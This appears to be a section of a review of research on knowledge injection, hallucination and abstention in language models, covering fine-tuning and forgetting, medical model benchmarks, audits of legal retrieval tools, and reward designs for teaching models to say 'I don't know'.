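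Here η is the learning rate and ū is the average answer vector, weighted by the model's current predictions. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also moves Milan toward Greece, because the model represents the two names similarly. A random identifier overlaps less with Milan, so learning a fact about it moves Milan less. These disturbances accumulate over many new facts, and the model forgets an old fact when they exceed the correct answer's lead over the next-best answer. It should therefore forget facts with a small lead first, which fits another result, that facts the smallest model knew only under some prompts fell from 64% to 43%.

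The equation correctly ranks the four kinds of name by how much forgetting they cause, but it gets the scale wrong. It predicts that the accumulated disturbance grows with the number of new facts times their average squared overlap. Based on the similarities that Kaplan and colleagues measured in the model's last layer, a million random identifiers would have at least 20 times the total overlap of 10,000 plausible names, yet they caused less forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues present the account as qualitative.

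Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, studied how far the hallucinations caused by new knowledge spread. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, major and university, and used continued pretraining to teach a small model the facts about 2,000 of them. They then fine-tuned four versions of the model on questions about all four attributes. In each version, the questions about one attribute covered only people who were not in the continued pretraining.

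| Test questions | All four attributes known | One attribute unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The same attribute, for people the model had learned about | 54% | 25% |
| The other three attributes | 54% | 53% |
| Real facts from Wikidata, a public database | 20% | 16% |

These are averages over the four versions. Almost all the damage was to the attribute with the unknown facts, but performance on unrelated real facts also fell. The other three attributes were affected less than the real facts, probably because the training data still included known examples of them.

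The mix of known and unknown examples within each attribute also mattered. Accuracy declined slowly when Dang and colleagues replaced a small share of one attribute's examples with unknown ones, but even a few unknown examples did serious damage once the remaining known ones were removed. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own records faces a realistic risk of this, because the model may know none of the facts of that type.

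The damage depended more on wording than on meaning. In a further experiment, Dang and colleagues trained the model on reasoning questions about unknown people, such as whether someone's birth year is odd, and then tested it on variants of those questions. Accuracy fell by 19% on variants with similar wording and the same meaning, by 17% on variants with similar wording but a different meaning, such as whether the year is even, and by only 7% on variants with the same meaning but different wording. Training on a different subject may therefore harm old knowledge more than the difference in subject suggests if the questions follow the same template.

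Neither study's explanation is complete by itself. Kaplan and colleagues changed only the names in the questions, and the damage still varied greatly, so wording cannot be the only cause. Dang and colleagues used the same kind of names but changed the wording, and they also found large differences.

### Lost knowledge or lost access

A model that fails on an old fact may have lost it or may only have trouble retrieving it. Dang and colleagues found that after training on unknown facts, the model attended less to the person's name when answering. They also found a remedy, which was to train on unknown facts first and finish with a small set of known ones. When the known facts made up 20% of the data, accuracy on the invented people came close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and accuracy on real facts was slightly higher than that model's. Mixing the same data in random order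 worked less well.

The known facts used at the end of training did not include the test facts, so the model must still have had many of the facts it seemed to have lost. Training on these known facts helped even with an attribute they did not cover. In this case, at least, part of the damage was to the model's general ability to retrieve facts, and practice on some facts restored that ability for others.

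The evidence that attention is the cause is less clear. When Dang and colleagues penalized changes in the attention layers' outputs, the model kept more of its accuracy on the damaged attribute and on real facts. But on the real facts, its attention to the names fell more than it did without the penalty. They argue that training on known facts normally increases attention to names, and that the penalty prevents this too.

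Continued pretraining can cause the same problem. Dang and colleagues trained the model on their question-and-answer pairs as plain running text. When they updated the weights after every 16 examples, replacing the known birth years with unknown ones lowered accuracy on birth years from 66% to 56%. When they updated after every example, the same replacement lowered it from 42% to 2%. They conclude that the number of updates matters most. They did not run this comparison on ordinary documents, which mix familiar and unfamiliar facts and vary more in wording.

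### Learning from a small set of documents

Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, trained Llama-2-7B on ordinary documents, 117 news articles from 2023 and 2024 that it could not have seen in its original training. They then tested the model with four questions about each article. Continued pretraining on the articles alone improved its answers only modestly. Adding reworded versions helped much more, and accuracy kept rising as the number of versions grew to 40.

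The best results came from four kinds of rewriting: a simple version, an encyclopedia-style one, a terse one and a set of questions and answers. With these, the model's accuracy came within a few points of what it achieved with the right article in its prompt. The question-and-answer versions may have made the test easier, because GPT-4o wrote both those versions and the test questions. Llama-2-7B could also write useful versions for itself, so the method does not depend on a stronger model that may already know the news.

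Abonizio and colleagues measured what the model forgot by averaging its accuracy on seven multiple-choice tests of common sense, school science and reading. A little training raised the average, but more training generally lowered it. The exception was simple paraphrasing, which showed no clear trend but also produced the least text. A method that added synthetic instructions caused the largest loss and taught the model little about the news.

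The initial rise probably does not reflect new knowledge. Abonizio and colleagues started from a chat model and scored the multiple-choice tests by the probability of each option, which may favor models recently trained to predict plain text. The tests also measure general ability more than factual reliability. They do not show whether the model made more false statements in open conversation or became worse at recognizing what it did not know.

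### Medical models against general ones

Medicine has many specialized models, and comparisons of them with general models give conflicting results, partly because of which general model is used. Measuring the effect of medical training requires comparing a medical model with the model it started from. A comparison with an unrelated general model also reflects differences in age, size and original training.

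The studies also test different abilities. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong et al., 2025) used Med-HALT, an existing medical hallucination benchmark. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (Pan, Jian et al., 2025) gave 15 models 131 difficult prompts and used an automated detector to find errors in the responses. *MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu et al., 2025) asked models to judge whether a given medical answer was false. *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination Across 5 Modalities* (Cao and Peng, 2026) tested models on 1,000 questions about medical images.

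| Study | Medical model | General model | Is the general model its base? | Result (medical vs. general) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Meditron, Med-Alpaca | o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash | No, newer and unrelated | Medical models often less resistant to hallucination |
| Pan and colleagues | MedGemma, HuatuoGPT | All the others tested | Mostly no | 64% vs. 67% of responses with an error |
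| Pan and colleagues | MedGemma | Gemma 3 | Yes | MedGemma better in every error category |
| Pandit and colleagues | UltraMedical (8B) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Same family | Detection score 0.62 vs. 0.52 |
| Cao and Peng | MedGemma-4B | Qwen3-VL-4B | No | 27.0% vs. 64.2% accuracy |
| Cao and Peng | LLaVA-Med-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Same family | 7.5% vs. 40.3% accuracy |

The result from Kim and colleagues is weak evidence about the effect of medical training, because the medical models were also older. Meditron and Med-Alpaca date from 2023, and Kim and colleagues group the medical models with earlier ones. *Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a study of neurons, has the same problem, since it found that three older medical models erred more than a newer general one.

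The gap between 64% and 67% in the study by Pan and colleagues is hard to interpret. It amounts to only about four prompts out of 131, and their detector was right on only 82% of the answers they used to check it. The general average also combines proprietary models, at 63%, with open ones. Both medical models are open, and the published averages imply a rate of about 77% for the other four open models. Medical training therefore looks more helpful when the medical models are compared with other open models than with all the general models, though the open models also differ in many other ways.

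Only the comparison between MedGemma and Gemma 3 clearly sets a medical model against its own base model, and Pan and colleagues report that MedGemma was significantly better. The prompts limit how far this result extends, because a physician chose only those on which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had hallucinated. The error rates are therefore much higher than one would expect on ordinary medical questions. The seven error categories also include unsafe advice and failure to follow instructions, which are not strictly factual errors.

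Medical training left MedGemma with at least one weakness of its base model, Gemma 3. Pan and colleagues changed the instructions on a medical exam from "only one option is correct" to "more than one option can be correct". The scores of both MedGemma and Gemma 3 dropped by more than 35%, while four other models stayed above 90%.

Pandit and colleagues conclude that general models detect false medical answers better than medical models do, but without a source passage the two groups had nearly equal average F1 scores, at 0.533 and 0.522. F1 combines the share of false answers a model detects with the share of the answers it flags that are actually false. If half the answers are false, a model that labels every answer false scores 0.67, so neither group did well. When the relevant source passage was supplied, the averages rose to 0.784 for general models and 0.660 for medical ones. General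 models gained more from the passage on average, but the groups also differ in model family and size.

In the same-family pair, by contrast, UltraMedical beat Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without the passage and trailed it only slightly with the passage (0.77 to 0.80). Pandit and colleagues also report that medical models seldom used a "not sure" option, but UltraMedical gave a definite answer to only 70% of the questions, compared with 98% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its F1 score fell from 0.62 to 0.59 when the option was available, so it was not choosing the right questions to abstain on.

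### Medical knowledge and misleading questions

Cao and Peng's benchmark shows the largest gaps in favor of general models, and the types of question explain much of these gaps. A quarter of the questions simply ask about a medical image. The rest come with the wrong kind of image, assume something false, or openly suggest a false answer.

| Model | Plain question | Wrong kind of image | False assumption | False suggestion |
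|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 51% | 52% | 2% | 2% |
| MedGemma-27B | 51% | 86% | 70% | 21% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 56% | 81% | 20% | 4% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 65% | 98% | 75% | 20% |

MedGemma-4B trails Qwen3-VL-4B by 14 points on plain questions and by 72 points on questions with a false assumption. The larger MedGemma matches the smaller one's accuracy on plain questions but handles false assumptions far better. Models that do equally well on the medical content can therefore differ greatly in how well they resist misleading questions.

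Cao and Peng suggest that fine-tuning on medical data can create an illusion of progress if it adds knowledge but weakens resistance to hallucination. They cannot establish this for MedGemma because they did not test its base model, Gemma 3. Scores also differ widely between generations of general models. Qwen3-VL-4B scored 64% overall, while the older but larger Qwen2-VL-7B scored only 40%. The 37-point gap between MedGemma-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B could therefore come largely from differences between Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL rather than from medical fine-tuning.

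Comparing LLaVA-Med with LLaVA-1.5 gives better evidence of harm because both models belong to the same family. LLaVA-Med scored 23% on plain questions, compared with 43% for LLaVA-1.5, and got none of the questions with false assumptions right. But Cao and Peng do not show that LLaVA-Med started from LLaVA-1.5, so differences between LLaVA versions may explain part of the gap.

### Effects outside the domain

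None of these medical studies tests its models on other subjects. The evidence on that comes from the smaller experiments, which suggest that learning many new facts by ordinary fine-tuning does modest harm outside the trained domain. In a version of their experiment that used only real questions, Dang and colleagues found an average drop of 37% on the type of fact with unknown examples and 7% on a broad set of other facts.

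Kaplan and colleagues also tried more typical training data, 15,000 general instructions and responses from the Alpaca collection. Before training, the smallest model's accuracy on a set of held-out facts was 82%. Ordinary fine-tuning first raised it, then lowered it to about 80%. Accuracy ended at 85% with self-distillation and 86% with training limited to the attention layers. All three methods also improved the model's responses to instructions. Forgetting is therefore avoidable in at least one small model, though nobody has shown that the same settings protect a large model through extensive medical training.

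The gains in this experiment are not evidence that learning facts in one domain improves truthfulness in others. Accuracy on old facts rose early in training, while the model was learning how to answer, and it stayed highest with the method that had blocked nearly all new facts in the earlier experiment. Abonizio and colleagues saw a similar early rise on their general tests. A medical model that does slightly better than its base model on history questions might just have learned the answer format. A fair test would therefore also need a control model with the same amount of training on question formats but no new medical facts.

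## Comparisons and audits of retrieval from curated sources

Retrieval doesn't change a model's weights, so adding new facts can't displace old ones, as it can in fine-tuning, and correcting a fact only requires editing a document. Legal software companies have marketed retrieval as a way to nearly eliminate hallucination, and researchers have audited several of their products.

### How retrieval works and where it fails

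Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) describe a fairly standard system in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*. They first split Wikipedia articles into chunks of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), with neighboring chunks overlapping by 300 tokens. Short chunks are easier to search and to fit in a prompt, but splitting can separate a rule from its exception, or a definition from the clause that relies on it, and the overlap only partly prevents this.

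The next step is indexing. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar vectors. With every vector scaled to length 1, the similarity between a question q and a chunk c is their inner product:

$$\mathrm{sim}(q,c) = q \cdot c = \cos\theta$$

Here θ is the angle between the two vectors, and vectors that point in the same direction score 1. Two texts can score high and still be about different things. In an example from *Generation-Augmented Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the question was about AbISCO-300, a substance that strengthens immune responses, but the search returned passages about AbISCO-100. An index can also lack the right document.

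The system fetches the 20 chunks of text most similar to the question. A second model, the reranker, reads the question alongside each chunk, and the system keeps the best four. The reranker can discard the relevant passage, and it can't recover one that the first search missed. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) report that the legal tool Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude" to define the "moral wrong doctrine", an unrelated term that concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases.

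Finally, the model receives the question and the chosen chunks, with an instruction to use only those chunks. It may still misread them or rely on what it learned in training. One Westlaw tool reported that a court had recognized players' property rights in the online game Second Life, but the passage it cited only described an announcement by the defendant, the company that runs the game.

### Retrieval against fine-tuning

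Ovadia and colleagues compared fine-tuning with retrieval in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023). Yang and colleagues note that such comparisons mostly used questions that need a single fact, and that retrieval often did as well as fine-tuning or better. They extended the comparison to multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts.

The experiments used three open models with about 7 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions. QASC covers school science, with eight options per question and a collection of 17 million sentences that the models can learn or retrieve from. The other set has over 10,000 four-option questions about events of 2024, after the models' original training. The science figures below are unweighted averages over seven subjects.

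| Questions | Model | No added knowledge | Continued pretraining | Retrieval | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 events | Mistral-7B | 28% | 32% | 65% | 81% |
| 2024 events | Llama-2-7B | 28% | 33% | 67% | 83% |
| 2024 events | Llama-2-7B-Instruct | 33% | 39% | 75% | 88% |
| Science | Mistral-7B | 35% | 36% | 61% | 80% |
| Science | Llama-2-7B | 36% | 37% | 63% | 81% |
| Science | Llama-2-7B-Instruct | 41% | 42% | 74% | 86% |

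Supervised fine-tuning performed best for every model and subject, and retrieval always came second. Continued pretraining added 4 to 7 points on the 2024 events and about 1 point on science.

The lead of supervised fine-tuning is hard to interpret. For the 2024 events, Yang and colleagues trained on questions written by DeepSeek-R1 and tested on questions written by GPT-4. Both sets came from the same 200-token passages, so the training set may have covered many of the tested facts in nearly the same form. The fine-tuned models also had a component built for choosing among the options, while the others chose the answer letter they gave the highest probability. Part of the gain may therefore reflect practice with the format, a possibility that Yang and colleagues raise about supervised fine-tuning in general. The method also needs questions and answers to train on, which a company doesn't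 have for a document it has just received.

The result for continued pretraining may be too low. Yang and colleagues trained only small add-on weights in the attention layers, and Kaplan and colleagues found that a model learned almost none of the new facts when only its attention layers were trained. The shared training settings also cut off every text at 300 tokens. If that limit applied to the 1,000-token chunks used for the 2024 events, training left out most of the material. Yang and colleagues also used only the original texts, without the rewritten versions that had improved Abonizio and colleagues' results.

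Li and colleagues also found that retrieval improved a model's answers and that fine-tuning improved them more. They tested Qwen3-8B, an open model, in two specialized fields, catalytic materials and immune-boosting additives, and GPT-4o graded the answers. In catalytic materials, the average grade was 6.1 for the unaided model, 6.8 with retrieval and 7.9 after fine-tuning on questions and answers from the field. In immune-boosting additives, the grades were 5.6, 6.0 and 6.7.

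Fine-tuning also lowered average accuracy on six general question sets outside the field, from 42.2% to 37.7%. A system that uses retrieval can turn it off for general questions and use the original model unchanged. Li and colleagues were promoting a rival method that outscored both fine-tuning and retrieval, so they had less reason to optimize either.

### The 2026 audit of legal tools

*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. Such counts don't give an error rate, since nobody knows how many filings relied on AI without trouble. They also provide little evidence about curated retrieval, because *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the cases reported by 2025 to consumer chatbots.

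Afane and colleagues tested Westlaw and LexisNexis products for comparing the laws of all fifty US states. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state lets people keep their benefits while starting a business. The answer key came from tables that attorneys at the US Department of Labor compile over six months. The audit also covered STARA, a research tool that some of the researchers had helped build.

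| System | Accuracy | Share of "yes" answers that were right | Share of existing laws found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "yes" every time | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| Best standard retrieval system | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, with the answer key corrected | 92% | 94% | 89% |

(The paper's abstract gives 70% for the standard system.) The two commercial products have similar accuracy but make opposite kinds of errors. Westlaw AI answered "yes" too often. For example, when asked which states may deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits, it often cited laws about deducting child support. Lexis+ AI missed most of the laws it should have found. When Afane and colleagues repeated 24 of the questions for three states at a time instead of fifty, half of Lexis+ AI's answers changed and its accuracy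 rose from 66% to 83%. Some of its errors must therefore come from how it searched or read its sources.

Westlaw's product accepts only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to cut the explanations that went with each question. This puts the product at a disadvantage in the comparison, though its customers face the same limit.

STARA's corrected score is not fully comparable with the other products' scores, which Afane and colleagues did not correct in the same way. Of STARA's 181 apparent false positives, 135 turned out to be real laws that the government attorneys had missed. Afane and colleagues also checked 47 of Westlaw AI's apparent false positives and found that only 5 were right. If that share held for all 596, a correction would add at most about 4 points to Westlaw AI's accuracy. A correction could raise or lower Lexis+ AI's score, because a corrected answer key would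 also turn some of its "no" answers into errors.

### The 2024 audit and the vendors' replies

In the spring of 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested the tools on 202 open-ended research questions. They registered the questions in advance so that they couldn't choose them based on how the tools performed. Eighty were general, such as bar exam questions, 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or date, 22 rested on a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

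Legal experts graded each response by hand. They counted a response as hallucinated if it contained any false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete. A separate grader agreed with the original label on 85% of a sample of 48 responses.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
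| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | more than 1 in 6 |

*How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reports that GPT-4, answering without retrieval, hallucinated on 43% of the questions. All three tools had lower rates, but these rates are shares of all questions, including those a system declined to answer, and the tools declined more often than GPT-4. Among responses that were either accurate or hallucinated, hallucinations made up 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw and nearly half for Ask Practical Law AI. Magesh and colleagues conclude that when Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI do answer, they are not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4. GPT-4 was also at a disadvantage in the comparison because its prompt told it not to hedge unless absolutely necessary.

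Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. A longer answer has more chances to include an error, and under this grading a single error makes the whole answer a hallucination.

The vendors disputed the results. Of the products from Thomson Reuters, Westlaw's parent company, the first version of the study tested only Ask Practical Law AI. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) objects that the study quoted a company executive's claim of "nearly zero" hallucinations, which was about a different product, AI-Assisted Research. Lerner reported for the legal news service Law360 Pulse that, according to the researchers, Thomson Reuters had denied them access to that product. When they later tested it, it hallucinated more than Ask Practical Law AI.

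Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, answered that internal tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it" (quoted in Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study*, 2024). LexisNexis told Lerner that its own research had found a lower hallucination rate. The company also used the Stanford study in its marketing piece *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, which highlights its lead over Thomson Reuters.

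Accuracy figures of 90% and 42% could both be correct for the same product. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions and say that their rates don't estimate how often customers see errors. Thomson Reuters may also have counted as accurate some answers that the researchers marked as incomplete or badly sourced. Without the company's questions and grading rules, outsiders can't tell how much each difference matters. The 2024 and 2026 audits also tested different products on different kinds of questions, so they don't show whether the tools have improved.

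### The collection and the skill of using it

These errors have different sources and carry over differently to new domains. Some come from the collection. Magesh and colleagues point out that tests of retrieval often assume every document is true and applicable, whereas a good legal database contains many overruled decisions and rules from other jurisdictions. Lexis+ AI described one precedent as good law and cited the case that had overturned it. Identifying which decisions still stand requires legal knowledge that someone has to keep up to date.

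Preparing the documents takes similar knowledge. STARA preserves the hierarchy of a legal code and attaches definitions and cross-references to each provision, which probably explains much of its lead over the standard system. It still missed rules that some states put in regulations, because its collection contained only statutes. It also used keyword filters to save computation, and these sometimes removed laws with unusual wording. A hospital building a medical tool could not reuse this work and would need to do the equivalent for medical documents.

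Reading the passages is a more general skill. Magesh and colleagues traced the likely causes of each hallucination, often finding more than one. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations and 28% of Lexis+ AI's, while failure to find the best sources contributed to 20% of Westlaw's and 47% of Lexis+ AI's. A better language model might therefore have helped Westlaw more than Lexis+ AI, which might have gained more from better search.

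Two comparisons suggest that general training improves a model's skill at reading retrieved text. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, retrieval raised the science scores of Llama-2-7B by 27 points and those of its instruction-tuned version by 33. In the medical tests by Pandit and colleagues, general models gained more from a source passage than medical models did. Neither comparison isolates reading skill, since the models differ in other ways.

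General models can also perform almost as well as specialized products. Briefly's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* describes a 2025 comparison of ChatGPT with three legal research tools. All four scored within four points of each other and above a baseline of human lawyers, and the legal tools did slightly better overall than ChatGPT. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part.

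### When the passages do not contain the answer

A model that uses retrieval also has to detect when the search has failed. Joren and colleagues (2025) call a context "sufficient" if it contains enough information to answer the question. They found that models often give a wrong answer when the context is insufficient, and that adding retrieved passages can make them less likely to abstain. Their remedy includes a second model that classifies the passages as sufficient or insufficient.

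Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Worlds*, measured the problem in newer models. FaithEval, one of their four benchmarks, pairs each question with passages that lack the answer, so models should always abstain. With a direct prompt, GPT-5.1 abstained on 5% of these questions, Llama 4 Scout on 25% and Mistral Small on 29%. A prompt that encouraged abstention raised GPT-5.1's rate to 39%. On FEVER, where only a third of the claims lacked sufficient evidence, the same prompt made GPT-5.1 abstain on 84% of claims and lowered its accuracy from 63% to 40%.

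Their own method tests whether an answer really comes from the passages. Software replaces the names of people, organizations and places with invented ones throughout the question and the passages, and shifts the dates. The model answers both the original and k renamed versions, called twin worlds, and the software translates any invented names in its answers back. The score is the share of twin worlds whose answer agrees with the original:

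$$s = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\pi_i^{-1}(y_i) = y\bigr]$$

Here y is the original answer, y_i is the answer in twin world i, and π_i⁻¹ reverses its renaming. With k set to 3, the system keeps the answer if at least two of the three agree, and otherwise abstains.

One question was which position the soccer player Gareth Bale played in his final season. The passage gives only the position he played for much of his career, winger. The model answered "winger" in all five ordinary samples, so a consistency check would not have caught the error. With Bale renamed, it answered "winger" once and twice answered that there was no information, so the score was 1/3 and the system abstained.

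The table shows how often GPT-5.1 abstained under several methods. For "Sufficiency rating", Nguyen and colleagues ran the method from Joren and colleagues. The questions in MIRAGE are answerable, so most abstentions on them are mistakes.

| Method | Abstained when the answer was missing (FaithEval) | Abstained on answerable questions (MIRAGE) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 5% | 1% |
| Prompt encouraging abstention | 39% | 6% |
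| Agreement between samples | 16% | 2% |
| Sufficiency rating | 71% | 50% |
| Twin Worlds | 70% | 0.5% |

Twin Worlds caught about as many unanswerable questions as the sufficiency rating and abstained needlessly far less often. Its advantage was smaller on FEVER, where it was 66% accurate, compared with 63% for the direct prompt and 67% for another method. It takes four model calls per question and about 3.8 seconds instead of 1.6.

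When Nguyen and colleagues used well-known names from Wikipedia instead of invented ones, a combined measure of correct answers and appropriate abstentions fell by 0.10 to 0.12. Models probably have associations with familiar names from training, which the renaming is meant to remove.

The method is a good candidate for a domain-general method because it needs no training and used the same list of invented names for all four benchmarks. However, the experiment did not test it in an unseen domain. Nguyen and colleagues chose the threshold using examples from all four benchmarks, which differ more in task than in subject, and much of the benchmarks' text comes from Wikipedia. The tuning probably helped only a little, because three twin worlds allow only four possible scores. A stricter test would fix the threshold on these benchmarks and then apply the method to legal or medical passages.

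Law would be a demanding case for Twin Worlds. The renaming covers people, organizations, places and dates, but a legal answer may depend on a clause or a defined term. Twin Worlds also checks only whether an answer follows from the passages, so if the search returns an overruled decision and the model reports it faithfully, the answer will probably pass.

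## Experiments that train models to abstain

Twin Worlds uses a process outside the model to decide whether to withhold an answer. Developers can instead train the model to say "I don't know", hoping it will also abstain when it should in subjects the training didn't cover.

### Unanswerable questions and unknown answers

Some questions are impossible for anyone to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't state the dog's weight. Other questions have an answer that a particular model lacks, such as an obscure person's birthday.

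A question is unanswerable because of the question itself or the text that comes with it, so people can label training examples once and reuse them for every model. Models differ in which answerable questions they can answer correctly, so training a model to abstain on the others requires labels made for that model. A model trained to detect when a problem omits a necessary weight may still be unable to distinguish the birthdays it can state correctly from those it can't.

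### Making the training data

Researchers use the model's own answers to decide which questions to label as unknown. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) used an early version of this method in *R-Tuning*, which many later studies copied. They asked the model each training question once, then fine-tuned it on the correct answers, adding "I am sure" where the model had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. In a variant, they replaced the answer with an expression of uncertainty. Later papers that test "R-Tuning" usually use something like this variant, relabeling the questions a model gets wrong as "I don't know".

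To test transfer, Zhang and colleagues trained on half the subjects in each of two question sets and tested on the other half. They scored how well the model's confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones. With a 13-billion-parameter model, R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning on the new subjects by 13 points in one question set and 10 in the other. With two smaller models, the results ranged from 3.5 points worse to 2.3 points better. Training on five question sets at once also improved the ranking on a sixth. Zhang and colleagues concluded that refusal is a "meta-skill" that does not depend on the task, but the clearest gains on new subjects appeared with only one of the three models.

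A single attempt gives a noisy label. If a model gets a question right 60% of the time, the question has a 40% chance of being labeled unknown after one attempt. Taking more samples reduces this noise but also changes what counts as known. Wei and colleagues relabel a question only if all 256 sampled answers are wrong. Under this rule, a question that the model gets right 1% of the time has a 92% chance of counting as known, and fine-tuning then trains the model to answer it.

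In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) tried to remove doubtful labels by training a probe on the model's activations to predict whether the model would answer correctly, then keeping only the quarter of examples on which the probe was most certain. After training on trivia, Llama-3-8B's combined score for answering what it knew and abstaining on the rest was 0.64 on search-engine questions, compared with 0.59 for R-Tuning, and 0.68 on science questions, compared with 0.64. Noisy labels therefore seem to explain some of the errors in new domains, but not most.

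### Rewarding abstention

Relabeling fixes what the model knows before training starts. Reinforcement learning instead scores the model's answers as it produces them. In the method that most of these studies use, the model gives a group of answers to the same question, and the software compares each answer's reward r_i with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

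Training makes answers with a positive advantage A_i more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

A two-valued reward gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention. If a group has three wrong answers and one abstention, all four earn −1, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If one of the three answers were right instead, it would get a positive advantage, and the abstention would get the same negative advantage as the two wrong answers. Training with this reward therefore never reinforces abstention and sometimes discourages it, so the model learns to guess. When Wei and colleagues trained with this reward, abstention fell almost to zero.

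A three-valued reward gives 0 for an abstention. In the group with three wrong answers, the abstention now has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has −0.58. An abstention has a positive advantage whenever the group contains more wrong answers than right ones, because the average reward is below zero. This matches the threshold rule with a penalty of one point, under which answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining if the chance of being right is above 50%. Wei and colleagues describe any group that contains a right answer as discouraging abstention, but by this arithmetic a group with one right answer, two wrong ones and an abstention still gives the abstention a small positive advantage.

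Changing the reward for abstention changes the threshold. If an abstention earns a, answering pays when 2p − 1 > a, where p is the chance of being right. Wei and colleagues tried three values with Llama-3.1-8B:

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays if p is above | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 58% | 15% | 27% |
| 0 | 50% | 57% | 24% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 51% | 34% | 16% |

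Raising the abstention reward from −0.5 to 0 reduced wrong answers by about 8 points and right answers by 1 point. Raising it again reduced wrong answers by only 4 points and right answers by 6 points, because the model began to over-abstain, increasingly declining questions it would have answered correctly.

### Abstention training with and without retrieval

Wei and colleagues presented the method with the neutral reward, which they call TruthRL, at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They trained only on CRAG, a set of factual questions that comes with web pages, and tested on CRAG and three question sets not used in training. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's averages over all four sets, so a quarter of each average comes from CRAG.

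| | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Wrong, of those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 32.1% | 14.8% | 53.1% | 62% |
| Retrieval only | 37.7% | 8.2% | 54.1% | 59% |
| Abstention training only | 31.0% | 48.5% | 20.5% | 40% |
| Both | 44.4% | 36.8% | 18.8% | 30% |

Retrieval gave the model more right answers but also made it abstain less, so the number of wrong answers did not fall. Abstention training cut wrong answers by three-fifths and barely changed accuracy, as expected of a method that adds no facts. Combining the two gave the most right answers and the fewest wrong ones.

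The documents account for only part of the accuracy gain from combining retrieval with training. With retrieval and the two-valued reward, the model got 52.2% right and 47.7% wrong, so training also improved its use of the passages. Compared with that version, abstention lowered the share of right answers by about 8 points. The poor result for retrieval alone is specific to this model, since with Qwen2.5-7B, retrieval alone lowered wrong answers from 61% to 47%.

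The improvement was nearly as large on question sets the model had not trained on. Without retrieval, abstention training cut Llama's wrong answers by 63% on CRAG, the training set, and by 61% on average across the three new sets. All four sets consist of factual questions, however, so this is transfer between similar tasks. Wei and colleagues also tried TruthRL on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, where it lowered wrong answers from 16% to 13% and accuracy rose slightly, from 83% to 85%.

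Their version of R-Tuning abstained on 91% of the math problems. Many of these abstentions may have been appropriate rather than excessive. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same factual questions cut the model's math accuracy to 16%, so the R-Tuning model may also have lost much of its ability to solve the problems.

The results also depend on accurate grading during training. When Wei and colleagues graded answers with fixed rules instead of a language model, the trained model abstained on 96% of CRAG questions and answered none correctly. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) reports that exact-match grading rejects some valid answers, and its own reinforcement learning experiments gave inconclusive results that varied from run to run. A separate model that selected which answers to show did better on trivia. The paper does not conclude that reinforcement learning can't teach abstention.

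### New subjects and new formats

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter test of transfer. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on 19,200 Google search questions from Natural Questions, then repeated the training with R-Tuning and with TruthRL's three-valued reward. The cells below give the percentages of right answers, abstentions and wrong answers, which may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

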